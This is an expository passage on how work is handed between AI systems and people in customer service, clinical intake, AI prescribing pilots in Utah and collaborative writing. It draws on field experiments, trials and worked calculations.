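Another option is to have some workers only supervise the AI. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had already annoyed, and they could lose touch with ordinary cases. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, asks "who wants that?" and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for such workers. Separate teams would also lose the benefit to other chats, which arose because the same people did both jobs.

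### AI that advises the worker

Seven months earlier, Alibaba had tried an AI that suggested messages to workers but never spoke to customers itself. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 5,940 Taobao workers, all with less than a year in the job. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, a randomly chosen 2,895 of them saw two suggested messages, one diagnosing the customer's problem and one offering a solution. They could send a suggestion as it was, edit it or ignore it.

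Access to the suggestions cut the time workers took to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.042 points, and customers were no more or less likely to return within three days.

These effects are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. To estimate the effect of using the tool, the researchers divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. On the days with ratings, access raised the average share of chats in which workers used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points, so the estimated effect of use on ratings is 0.042 / 0.228, or about 0.18 points. This method assumes that the tool makes no difference to workers when they don't use it, and the estimate applies only to workers who used the tool because they were given access.

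When workers used the suggestions, customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief confirmation. If a worker opens with the right diagnosis, the customer doesn't have to explain the problem. A good handoff note serves the same purpose.

The results differed greatly between workers. Access to the AI raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings before the experiment. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers contacted Taobao again within ten minutes. These workers diagnosed problems faster with the AI, but they then seem to have spent more time on other chats and left customers waiting for later replies.

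Ni and colleagues tested several other explanations, such as the best workers getting harder cases or worse suggestions, and found little support for them. The size of the gain for the lowest fifth of workers is less certain. Some were in that group because they had a bad month, and their ratings would have recovered without AI. Comparing them with similar workers who had no AI should remove this recovery from the estimate. But the ratings of the lowest fifth with AI rose by 0.80 points in total, almost exactly the estimated effect of the AI, which would mean that similar workers without it hardly recovered at all.

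In both Alibaba experiments, the AI saved time without making customers less likely to return. Ni and colleagues point out that the suggestions gave workers no new powers, so they still couldn't give refunds that the rules forbade. Ratings rose a little when the AI advised a worker and fell by 0.41 when it talked to the customer. The experiments used different systems, workers and kinds of chat, so comparing them isn't a clean test of the two arrangements.

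Zhang and Narayandas, in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026), studied a similar adviser at a company that sold subscriptions. They used 256,934 chats from December 2020 to November 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The company gave its workers the tool on different dates, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the 138 workers replied 22% faster with AI, and their messages showed more empathy and contained more information and solutions. For a brand-new worker, the estimated cut in response time was about 70%.

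Customers' mood improved most when the AI had something to offer. For example, when one customer wanted to cancel because of a special diet, the AI suggested a low-fat plan instead. The AI did little for customers who complained repeatedly. In one such case, it correctly traced a series of wrong deliveries to a new fulfilment centre, and the company offered credits, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". The case should have gone to whoever ran the fulfilment centre. A handoff to a customer service worker only helps if that worker can fix the problem or knows who can.

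The study also found that when a fully automated bot had failed and a worker using AI took over, a very quick reply made customers suspect they were still talking to the bot. Slower replies improved their mood. Workers also used the AI's suggestions a little less after a bot had misunderstood the customer, either because they trusted the AI less or because they expected the customer to trust it less.

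A company could make its workers wait before they reply, but that wastes everyone's time. It might work just as well for the worker to begin with a detail that shows a person has read the case, such as "I can see you're still missing 55 yuan," though the experiment didn't test this.

*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, by Zhang and Narayandas, reports that AI advice made workers who only answered chats feel better, but made those who also worked in other channels feel worse. The paper attributes the decline to workers getting used to the AI, which made work without it feel harder by comparison. A company that provides AI for only part of a job should therefore ask workers how they feel about the rest of it.

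### A fast bot or a slower person

Some companies let customers choose whether to start with a bot or wait for a person. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) reports a survey of 400 people. Nearly four in five chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with about a quarter to a third of those who contacted a person. But chatbots solved only 34% to 42% of the problems, while human staff solved 79% to 87%.

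Suppose a person always solves the problem, and a bot solves it with probability $p$. If the bot fails, the customer joins the queue for a person. Let $b$ be the time with the bot, $q$ the time in the queue and $h$ the time with the person. The average times are then

$$T_{\text{person}} = q + h \qquad\qquad T_{\text{bot}} = b + (1-p)(q + h)$$

Starting with the bot is faster on average when $b < p(q+h)$, where $b$ is the time the bot takes, $p$ is the share of cases it solves, $q$ is the wait for a person and $h$ is the time the person takes. If the queue takes 6 minutes, the person 4 and the bot 2, starting with the bot saves time on average when it solves more than 20% of cases. If it solves 40%, the average case takes 8 minutes rather than 10.

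Kagan and colleagues tested whether people choose this way. Participants made 33 choices between two such channels, then sat through three of their choices in real time. Their pay was fixed, so a poor choice meant a longer wait. In every version of the experiment, people chose the two-stage channel less often than they would have if saving time were their only goal.

To find out why, the researchers removed parts of the situation. In one version, participants saw no mention of a bot or a person, and the two-stage channel always had both stages, each of known length. Someone who cared only about total time would have chosen this channel in 5.5 of every 11 decisions on average, but participants chose it in about 4.4 because they disliked being passed on. When the researchers made the second stage uncertain again, people chose the channel even less often. Calling the first stage a chatbot reduced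 the channel's use further only when the waits were long.

In a separate test of two-stage services, 51 out of 100 participants chose a service that started with a bot over an otherwise identical one that started with a person. People seem to object less to the bot itself than to the risk of having to start again. The quality of the handoff therefore matters even to customers who never need one, because they consider that risk when deciding whether to try the bot.

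The researchers found two simple ways to make the bot more attractive. When waits were long, showing people the average total time for each channel helped. When waits were short, people used the bot more if it admitted when it couldn't solve a problem instead of always proposing a solution. A model fitted to the results also suggests giving customers a slightly shorter wait for a person if the bot has failed them. A 10% shorter wait could reduce staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7% in a moderately busy service, because more people would try the bot first. These figures come from simulations of choices in short online tasks, so a real service might save less.

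Customers may also dislike bots because they see them as a way for the company to cut costs. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Wharton Blueprint for Effective AI Chatbots* reports that, for this reason, people rated chatbots 8.5% lower than humans for the same service. This could partly explain why Taobao's customers gave lower ratings to chats that the AI finished alone, even though those customers didn't return more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI's communication style caused the lower ratings.

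### When the customer has to act too

In the refund case, the worker could pay the missing money without the customer's help. Technical support is often harder because the customer has to do some of the steps. If a phone has no data connection, the AI may be able to see that the account is in order, but only the customer can look at the screen and turn off flight mode.

τ²-bench (Barres et al., 2025), a test from the customer service AI company Sierra, gives an AI agent and a simulated customer tools that change the same system. In the telecoms cases, the agent can look up and change the account, and the customer can check and change the phone's settings. The agent has to work out what is wrong, tell the customer what to do, and find out whether it worked. The test then checks whether the system ended up in the right state.

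In tests, agents did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled both sides, so part of their difficulty lay in communication and not in diagnosis. A customer told to "reset your network settings" may not know where to find them. The agent needs to ask what the customer sees afterwards, because a customer who says "done" may have changed the wrong setting.

Models soon became much better at this. No model in the original paper scored above 49% on the telecoms cases, but two months later, in August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 97%. The AI in the Taobao experiment was a year older than GPT-5, and stronger models have appeared since. A current system would probably make fewer technical mistakes than Taobao's did, and could handle more than the small share of chats that Alibaba gave its AI.

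But technical failures were the ones Taobao's workers could already repair. The test's simulated customers don't rate the service or lose patience as people do, so a high score doesn't show that real customers will like a chat. If the AI solves more cases, the ones it passes on will tend to be harder, and workers will have fewer easy cases between the hard ones.

### What a containment rate hides

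Companies often judge service AI by its containment rate, the share of cases it closes without a person. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive. 700 are easy and would take a person 6 minutes each, and 300 are hard and would take 14 minutes each. An AI that closes all the easy cases has a containment rate of 70%, but those cases account for only half of the 8,400 minutes people would need to handle all 1,000.

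The AI has removed 70% of the cases but only half of the work. A manager who cut staff by 70% would leave 2,520 minutes of work time for 4,200 minutes of work. The remaining staff could handle 180 of the 300 hard cases, and the other 120 would wait. Even a 50% cut would be too large, because it would leave no spare time, and a queue grows very long when the people serving it are always busy.

The calculation also assumes that every case the AI closes stays closed. Suppose 70 of the 700 customers come back, and a worker needs 9 minutes for each instead of 6 because the customers are frustrated. That adds 630 minutes, which brings the human workload to 4,830 minutes. The containment rate is still 70% if the company looks only at how each customer's first contact ended.

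Customers can also be unhappy with a case that stays closed. On Taobao, the AI finished 35% of its matched chats alone, all of which count as successes in a containment rate. These chats were much faster than the matching human chats, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. Weighted by their share of chats, they account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings across the four groups.

Measuring containment can also discourage staff from stepping in early. When a Taobao worker took over a chat without waiting for an alert, the case no longer counted as contained, yet customers did better than when a worker arrived after an alert about frustration. A supervisor under pressure to keep containment high would have a reason to wait. It would be more useful to measure how many minutes staff spend on each problem that stays solved, including later contacts, and to compare ratings for cases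 the AI closed with those for cases it passed on.

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised, saying that its original assessment hadn't adequately considered everything relevant to the business and that the jobs were not redundant. A count of calls that never reached a person doesn't measure how long the remaining calls took.

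The payments company Klarna is a less clear example. According to the Tuck School of Business article, Klarna replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024, then scaled the system down and brought people back. Klarna's own account is less dramatic. In February 2024, it said that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept using the AI, and in November 2025 it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the recruiting began.

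## Clinical intake: preparing a patient for the clinician

Intake is the work done before a clinician sees a patient: collecting the history of the complaint, checking whether it is urgent, directing the patient to the right person, and preparing that person for the visit. Receptionists and nurses have long done this work with the help of paper forms, and an AI agent can now do much of it in one chat. The agent usually passes every patient on to a clinician, however well the chat went, whereas an AI in customer service passes on only the cases it can't finish.

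### Chest discomfort on a Tuesday evening

Pilar, who is 58, opens her clinic's app at 7:40 on a Tuesday evening to book an appointment for heartburn. When the AI asks what she feels, she describes a pressure in her chest that comes on when she climbs stairs and stops when she rests. The pressure started two weeks ago.

The AI should ask about signs of danger next, because the answers determine whether the interview should continue. If she has the pressure now, or is sweating or short of breath, the AI should drop its other questions and tell her to call an ambulance. If she feels well, the AI can go on to ask about her medicines and past illnesses, but a clinician still needs to hear about the pressure soon, since pressure that comes with effort and fades with rest can be a sign of heart disease.

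Four people depend on this chat, and they need different things from it.

| | What they expect from the intake | When they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilar | How worried to be, and what happens next | Before she closes the app |
| Receptionist | How soon she needs a visit, and with whom | Before offering her a time |
| Nurse | Any warning signs, and the questions she hasn't answered | Within minutes if there is a warning sign |
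| Doctor | A short account of the complaint, her medicines, and what is still unclear | Just before the visit |

If the AI waits until the chat ends and then sends everyone the same document, the receptionist has to search a medical history for one line about timing, and the nurse may learn of a warning sign twenty minutes after Pilar typed it.

Suppose Pilar mentions at 7:50 p.m. that the pressure also woke her last night, which is more worrying because she was resting. The AI marks the chat as urgent and puts it in the nurse's inbox, but the nurse left at six and won't open the inbox until eight in the morning. This would pass a test of whether the AI recognises urgency, but nobody acts on the message for twelve hours. The AI has to know who is on duty, get confirmation from that person, and have another route if none comes. At this clinic, the only safe route after six may be to send Pilar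 to emergency care.

Pilar also needs to know who has read her answers. If the chat closes with "Thank you, your care team has your information," she may assume a nurse has read them and isn't concerned, and go to bed. A better message would be "Nobody at the clinic has read this yet, and you shouldn't wait for us. Please go to the emergency department now." In *Beyond the Waiting Room*, a study of intake chatbots with 33 walk-in patients, participants stressed that a clinic should set expectations before and after the chat.

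The summary for the doctor can mislead even if every fact in it is true. If it begins "Heartburn for two weeks, probably reflux," the doctor may ask about meals and antacids and never learn that the patient feels chest pressure on stairs. Psychologists call this anchoring, meaning that an early guess shapes how a person looks for and weighs later evidence. The summary could instead begin, "Chest pressure on stairs for two weeks, gone after rest, woke her once. She thinks it is heartburn." This is longer, but it leaves the diagnosis open.

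### The PreA trial

The strongest evidence that AI intake can help a busy clinic comes from a randomized trial at two hospitals in western China, where specialists often see patients without a referral. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that questioned patients by voice or text and then wrote a report for the specialist. The trial assigned patients to use PreA alone, with help from staff, or not at all. The analysis covered 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields.

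| Average | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 minutes | None |
| Specialist's time reading the report | 0.25 minutes* | 0.07 minutes |
| Length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of the report's help in coordinating care (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

*Average for both groups that used PreA.

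Consultations were 28.7% shorter with the PreA chatbot. Including reading time, a specialist spent about 3.4 minutes on each patient instead of 4.5, or 24% less. Patients spent three and a half minutes using the chatbot, but they waited about half an hour on average anyway. Help from staff made no significant difference, so a hospital could probably offer the chatbot without assigning someone to explain it.

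Specialists spent only 15 seconds reading PreA's report, enough for 60 words at 240 words a minute. The report covered the patient's symptoms, medical and family history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment, and included a brief summary, so they can't have read all of it closely. A more complete history might get higher ratings from expert evaluators without giving the specialist anything more to use, and could make the important line harder to find.

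The coordination score rose from 1.73 to 3.69, but the report in the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex. The rise shows that a report is more useful than almost no report, not that PreA does better than a nurse with a short form. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI intake, points out that PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the trial can't show how much the history alone contributed.

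Participating specialists saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar specialists outside the trial. Tao and colleagues matched the two groups on specialty, shift, seniority and other factors, but didn't assign doctors to them at random. The time PreA saved seems too small to explain the whole difference of 3.7 patients. The trial had about 12 PreA patients per specialist, and saving 1.1 minutes on each adds up to roughly 14 minutes. Even if all 12 patients came on the same shift, that would be enough time for only about three more consultations.

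To check for anchoring, the researchers trained a program to tell the notes of specialists who had seen a PreA report from the notes of those who hadn't. It did little better than chance, and the two groups recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, which the researchers had also made difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. They are weaker evidence against anchoring in individual cases, because the specialists left many parts of their notes blank, and a specialist who wrongly accepts "reflux" from the report writes a note that looks like any other note about reflux.

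Training an agent on how its colleagues work can make it worse at intake. Before the trial, the researchers trained a second version of PreA on recordings of 515 local consultations. In tests with simulated patients, experts rated its diagnoses 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the original. The second version had picked up the doctors' shortcuts, such as skipping parts of the history, and their unfriendly tone. An intake agent needs to learn what the doctor will read and when, but it shouldn't limit its questions to those a doctor asks with only four minutes per patient.

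### A draft for the doctor to approve

PreA's patients saw a specialist within minutes of the chat. But if the doctor reads the case hours later, the patient may act in the meantime on what the AI told her. To address this, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025) stopped guardrailed AMIE, their version of Google's medical chatbot, from giving individual advice.

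One part of the system interviews the patient. A second part checks each of the first part's replies before the patient sees it and removes any diagnosis or recommendation meant for that patient. After the interview, a third part writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor then reviews the note beside the full transcript, makes any needed edits, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

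The test of this used actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario with the AI, with an early-career doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to withhold advice and write the same kind of note. More experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview.

| | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
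|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message to the patient approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The reviewing doctors spent about 40% less time on an AI case than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably underestimates the clinicians in the comparison, who don't normally work by text or refuse to say what they think is wrong.

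The arrangement relies on the reviewing doctor to catch the AI's mistakes, and the evidence that doctors do so is mixed. The doctors' edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnoses in only about 7% of scenarios and reduced it in 22%. Independent evaluators approved of the doctors' final decisions on the AI's cases only half the time. When they disapproved, it was mostly because they thought the notes needed different editing. The AI's notes were wordy, and doctors often shortened them by cutting the reasons for the diagnosis. But doctors also often added an escalation, such as sending the patient for more urgent care, which could matter more to Pilar than all the other edits.

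### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE in a working primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician seeing the patient, usually a doctor.

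A separate doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. Supervisors spoke up three times, for instance to rule out an emergency or explain when to seek emergency care, but none of the 100 chats needed stopping. That is encouraging but doesn't exclude an uncommon problem. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100.

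AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice was right in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE had no access to the patients' records and couldn't examine anyone.

The handoff was less reliable than the chat. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported that they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Other clinicians received transcripts outside their preparation time and had to review the same patient more than once. Connecting AMIE to the record system could fix the delivery, but someone would still have to decide when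 each transcript should arrive.

Clinicians who had read the material called it helpful in 75% of 44 surveys, and in 57% they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the visit. In interviews, some said they could check a history instead of collecting it, which left more time for advice. Others in the study worried about anchoring. There is some basis for that worry. The confidence in AMIE's reasoning rose as a chat went on whether or not its final list was right, so a confident summary doesn't show that the doctor can skip a question.

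In two chats that the researchers had to exclude, the clinic's recorded reason for the visit wasn't what the patient really wanted to discuss. One concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health, neither of which AMIE was allowed to handle. Pilar's "heartburn" is the same kind of problem. The receptionist can only book for the complaint the patient names, so an intake agent that discovers a different one has to tell the receptionist as well as the doctor.

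The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made the visits shorter or better. Because a doctor watched each chat, AMIE also couldn't save doctors' time overall. This supervision was a sensible safeguard for a first trial, but a clinic that removed it would be using AMIE in a way the study didn't test.

A shorter visit may also leave a patient without the reassurance they wanted. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* compared a chatbot with a doctor's explanation for 86 patients about to have a CT scan. Patients found both equally clear, and those who had used the chatbot needed two minutes with the doctor afterwards instead of more than three. But the doctors scored higher on relieving patients' concerns, with 8.3 out of 10 compared with 6.5 for the chatbot. Pilar may leave well informed but still frightened if her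 doctor uses the time that intake saves to see another patient.

### Missed urgency, literacy and language

These trials provide little evidence about the patients for whom intake matters most. The Boston clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies, and none of the participating patients went on to emergency care. In the simulated consultations, guardrailed AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians (40% and 52%). It could still fail to ask Pilar whether the pressure ever wakes her. Google has since released better models than those used in both versions of AMIE, so a current system may well ask about more of the warning signs.

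A clinic could make the AI follow an approved set of questions instead. *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a system that chooses a medical flowchart for the patient's problem and follows it. In more than 30,000 simulated conversations, the system followed the steps with over 99% accuracy but chose the right flowchart only about 84% of the time. If it chose the heartburn flowchart, it could follow every step correctly and still give Pilar the wrong advice.

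Lowering the bar for an alert catches more urgent cases but also gives the nurse more false alarms. Suppose 200 people a day use the intake chat and two of them need urgent attention. An AI that recognises 95% of urgent cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others will send the nurse about 22 alerts a day, of which roughly two are real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all takes nearly two hours. That is a reasonable use of time to avoid missing a heart attack, provided the clinic sets those hours aside for the nurse. Otherwise, the alerts will sit in another queue. Even a recognised case needs an appointment, and the agents in the simulated clinic of *Worse Together* often chose a later day to avoid moving a routine patient.

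The evidence on literacy is somewhat better. The PreA trial included 313 people with no more than a primary school education, and consultations became shorter at every level of education. PreA accepted speech, simplified its language, and let relatives answer for patients, which they did in about a fifth of cases. However, all participants had to be able to communicate through a mobile phone, and shorter consultations don't show that the chatbot understood the patients.

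The Boston study excluded people whose records didn't list English as their primary language and people who had only a phone. About 7% of enrolled patients couldn't finish because of device problems, and the supervisors found that older patients often needed more time. None of the three trials compared patients by first language. Someone answering in a second language might write "burning" when she means pressure because she doesn't know a better word, and the AI would then ask about food. A clinic that finds its AI intake works well on average should still check who dropped out or never started, and keep a phone line open for them.

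### Replies that doctors only have to check

Clinics used AI to draft replies to patients' messages before they let it conduct interviews, and the early results on time savings were mostly disappointing. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with AI drafts spent about 22% more time reading, wrote replies that were about 18% longer, and took no less time to reply. This isn't very surprising, since a doctor has to read the draft as well as the patient's message. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues (2024) followed 162 clinicians, who used about a fifth of the drafts. They saved no time either, but reported a lighter workload and less burnout.

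Biro and colleagues (2025) later tested whether doctors notice errors in AI drafts. They gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with planted errors in four of the drafts. Most of the doctors missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. The sample was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients, but the findings are consistent with the results for guardrailed AMIE, where experienced doctors approved nearly all the drafts and their edits seldom improved the diagnosis. Requiring a doctor to approve every message usefully makes someone responsible for it, but doesn't ensure that the doctor finds the mistakes.

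Drafting a reply for a doctor to approve could also delay help for Pilar. If she writes that the pressure has come back, telling her immediately to call an ambulance is better than leaving a well-phrased answer in a doctor's inbox. A clinic can approve that instruction in advance so that the AI can send it without waiting.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI then proposes a topical treatment, and people with severe or complex acne go to a doctor. The pilot divides the work between the AI and physicians in three stages, according to the company's announcement, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

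| Stage | What the AI does | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, for at least four weeks | Proposes a prescription | Two physicians independently approve each one before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients, for at least eight weeks | Issues the prescription | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | Issues the prescription | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

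To move to the next stage, the AI has to agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing.

Here the AI gains autonomy in stages, as users of Google's workplace agent wanted, but the company must meet set targets before it advances. The targets can catch common problems better than rare ones. Even if all 500 patients avoid serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.6%. If 10 of a month's 1,000 prescriptions are unsuitable, the final random sample of 10% has about a 35% chance of missing them all. The extra review of side effects helps with mistakes that patients notice, and patients can message a physician at any time.

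The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The agreement relaxes certain rules for the company but is not an endorsement.

The case for faster access is that many people now wait a long time for a doctor or don't see one. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI policy office, points to a shortage of workers, long waits and high prices. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, argues that dermatologists should spend their time on melanoma rather than basic acne. If a physician permanently had to approve every prescription, the company could serve only as many people as its physicians had time for.

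Doctors argued for closer review earlier in the year, when Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Fortune (2026), the state hoped to reduce costs and lapses in medication and to relieve rural doctors. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania objected that the state was in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). He wants such systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, though he isn't necessarily against AI prescribing.

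In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend that pilot. The state refused the next day. Its letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still approved every renewal. That was a fair answer in April, but it applies only to the first stage, and the board was concerned about an AI that acts without a doctor's approval. The letter's better argument for the later stages is that the state requires safe results before each stage and can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks.

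In early results covering five months, Doctronic's AI generally agreed with physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This evidence is limited because the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review.

Agreement with physicians also can't settle the argument about access. An AI that is slightly worse than a dermatologist could help someone who would otherwise get no treatment but harm someone who would have seen the dermatologist. Boyd told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports include the number of patients and their outcomes. Utah would learn more if the company also asked each patient at the start what they would have done without the app.

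Nolla chose acne because it is well understood and low-risk, and so a reasonable condition for trying both arrangements. If a physician takes a day to approve a cream, the patient loses little. With chest pressure, either a day's delay or a wrong answer can be fatal, so a fast intake helps Pilar most by getting her to a clinician sooner.

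## Writing with several people

In the clinics, one doctor approved the AI's message and was responsible for it. When several people write a text together, no one person approves it while they are writing, because each can change the others' sentences. They therefore have to keep track of who owns each passage, whose voice it is in and which parts are settled. Once they send the text off, readers will assume that every author agrees with all of it.

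### A sentence that took an hour to agree

Suppose Ruth, Olek and Marta are asking a foundation to fund next year's conference. Olek wants to promise free travel to all 30 speakers, which would cost €12,000 at €400 each. Marta doesn't want to promise anything. After an hour they settle on "We expect to help with travel for up to ten speakers, depending on final costs." The sentence is clumsy, but "up to ten" limits the cost to €4,000, and "expect to help" isn't a promise, so they can withdraw the offer if money runs short.

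They then ask the agent to improve the proposal, and it writes, "We will cover our speakers' travel costs." This is shorter and clearer, but it is what Olek wanted before the discussion. Marta may not notice, since the sentence is still about travel. If she does, she may think Olek changed it. The foundation will read it as a promise from all three.

Meanwhile, Ruth is halfway through writing the paragraph on the conference's aims. She has left two versions of one sentence because she hasn't decided whether the event is mainly for researchers or for teachers. The agent merges them into one sentence about "a diverse audience of researchers and teachers". The paragraph now looks finished, so Olek plans the programme around an aim that Ruth never chose.

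The wording doesn't show that one sentence is settled and the other unfinished. A colleague might know from the meeting, or from seeing Ruth's cursor in the paragraph. Google Docs has let people watch each other's edits since 2010. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) notes that awareness of other writers affects what each one does, but that AI writing tools often work in turns instead. If an agent copies Ruth's paragraph and returns a better version two minutes later, it may overwrite what she has typed since.

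### Small edits that change the meaning

Telling the agent to correct only the grammar may not protect the compromise. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each came with an expert's comments and the student's revision. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three small commercial models and compared the models' output with the students' revisions.

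The students typically changed their mix of nouns, pronouns and other kinds of word by less than 5%. The models, even when told to make minimal edits, used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model asked for a grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. In a joint text, the writers might have agreed to that sentence only because it said "perhaps".

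Conflicting instructions don't seem to explain the result. Some of the experts' comments were about content, so the models' instructions did partly conflict, but the models changed the essays' emotional language even more when they weren't given the comments.

Larger models have a similar tendency. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. When asked to preserve the writer's voice, the models made smaller changes, but mostly in the same direction. The request did more to stop them from adding flourishes than from removing contractions and first-person words. If Ruth writes "I started this conference because I was tired of talks nobody could follow," the agent may return "The conference addresses a need for accessible presentations."

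Somebody would have to tell even a perfect proofreader that the travel sentence is a compromise, though newer models may be better at leaving text alone.

### Fourteen teams and their agents

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) studies how teams handle agents inside a shared text. The researchers built an editor and gave it to 14 teams for a week. The 30 participants, mostly university staff and students, worked on a text of their own or, if they had none, an essay about AI in daily life. The researchers logged what the participants did and interviewed each team afterwards.

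Anyone on a team could create an agent by filling in a profile with its role, expertise and skills. People could mention the agent in a comment on a selected passage, or give it a task from a shared list. Some tasks ran automatically, for example when everyone had gone offline. The whole team could see every profile, task and reply.

The agents, which ran on GPT-4o mini, wrote suggestions in comments but couldn't change the text themselves. A person decided whether to use the suggestions. The researchers chose this design because earlier studies had found that co-writers can take an edit as criticism.

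The teams created 39 agents, and treated each agent's profile as its creator's property but its output as the team's. Anyone could edit any profile, but the agent's creator made 10 of the 11 later changes. One participant said of a partner's agents, "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda." Yet people readily used each other's agents and accepted or rejected the agents' suggestions.

People were far more willing to use suggestions they had asked for at a particular place in the text. Agents added 376 comments while running tasks on the document, and people used only 16 suggestions from them. People wrote 92 comments and used 136 of the suggestions that agents made in reply. The comparison is approximate because one team's logs are incomplete. A reply appears where someone is already working, while a task can scatter comments over the whole document. Some participants felt overwhelmed and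 ignored the comments, and Google's Team Agent had annoyed its users in the same way.

On average, people accepted an agent's suggestion after about two minutes if they had requested it themselves, and after an hour if a colleague had. Suggestions that the requester neither accepted nor rejected became small jobs for the others.

Most participants preferred to start the agents by hand. One said, "You're always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents," although the editor required a person to approve every change. Others found automatic tasks useful, including one who came back to a summary of what the team had done in the meantime.

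Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the teams treated the agents as shared tools rather than as members. That may partly reflect the study's design, since an agent that can only comment has little chance to act as a co-author. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the agents improved anyone's text.

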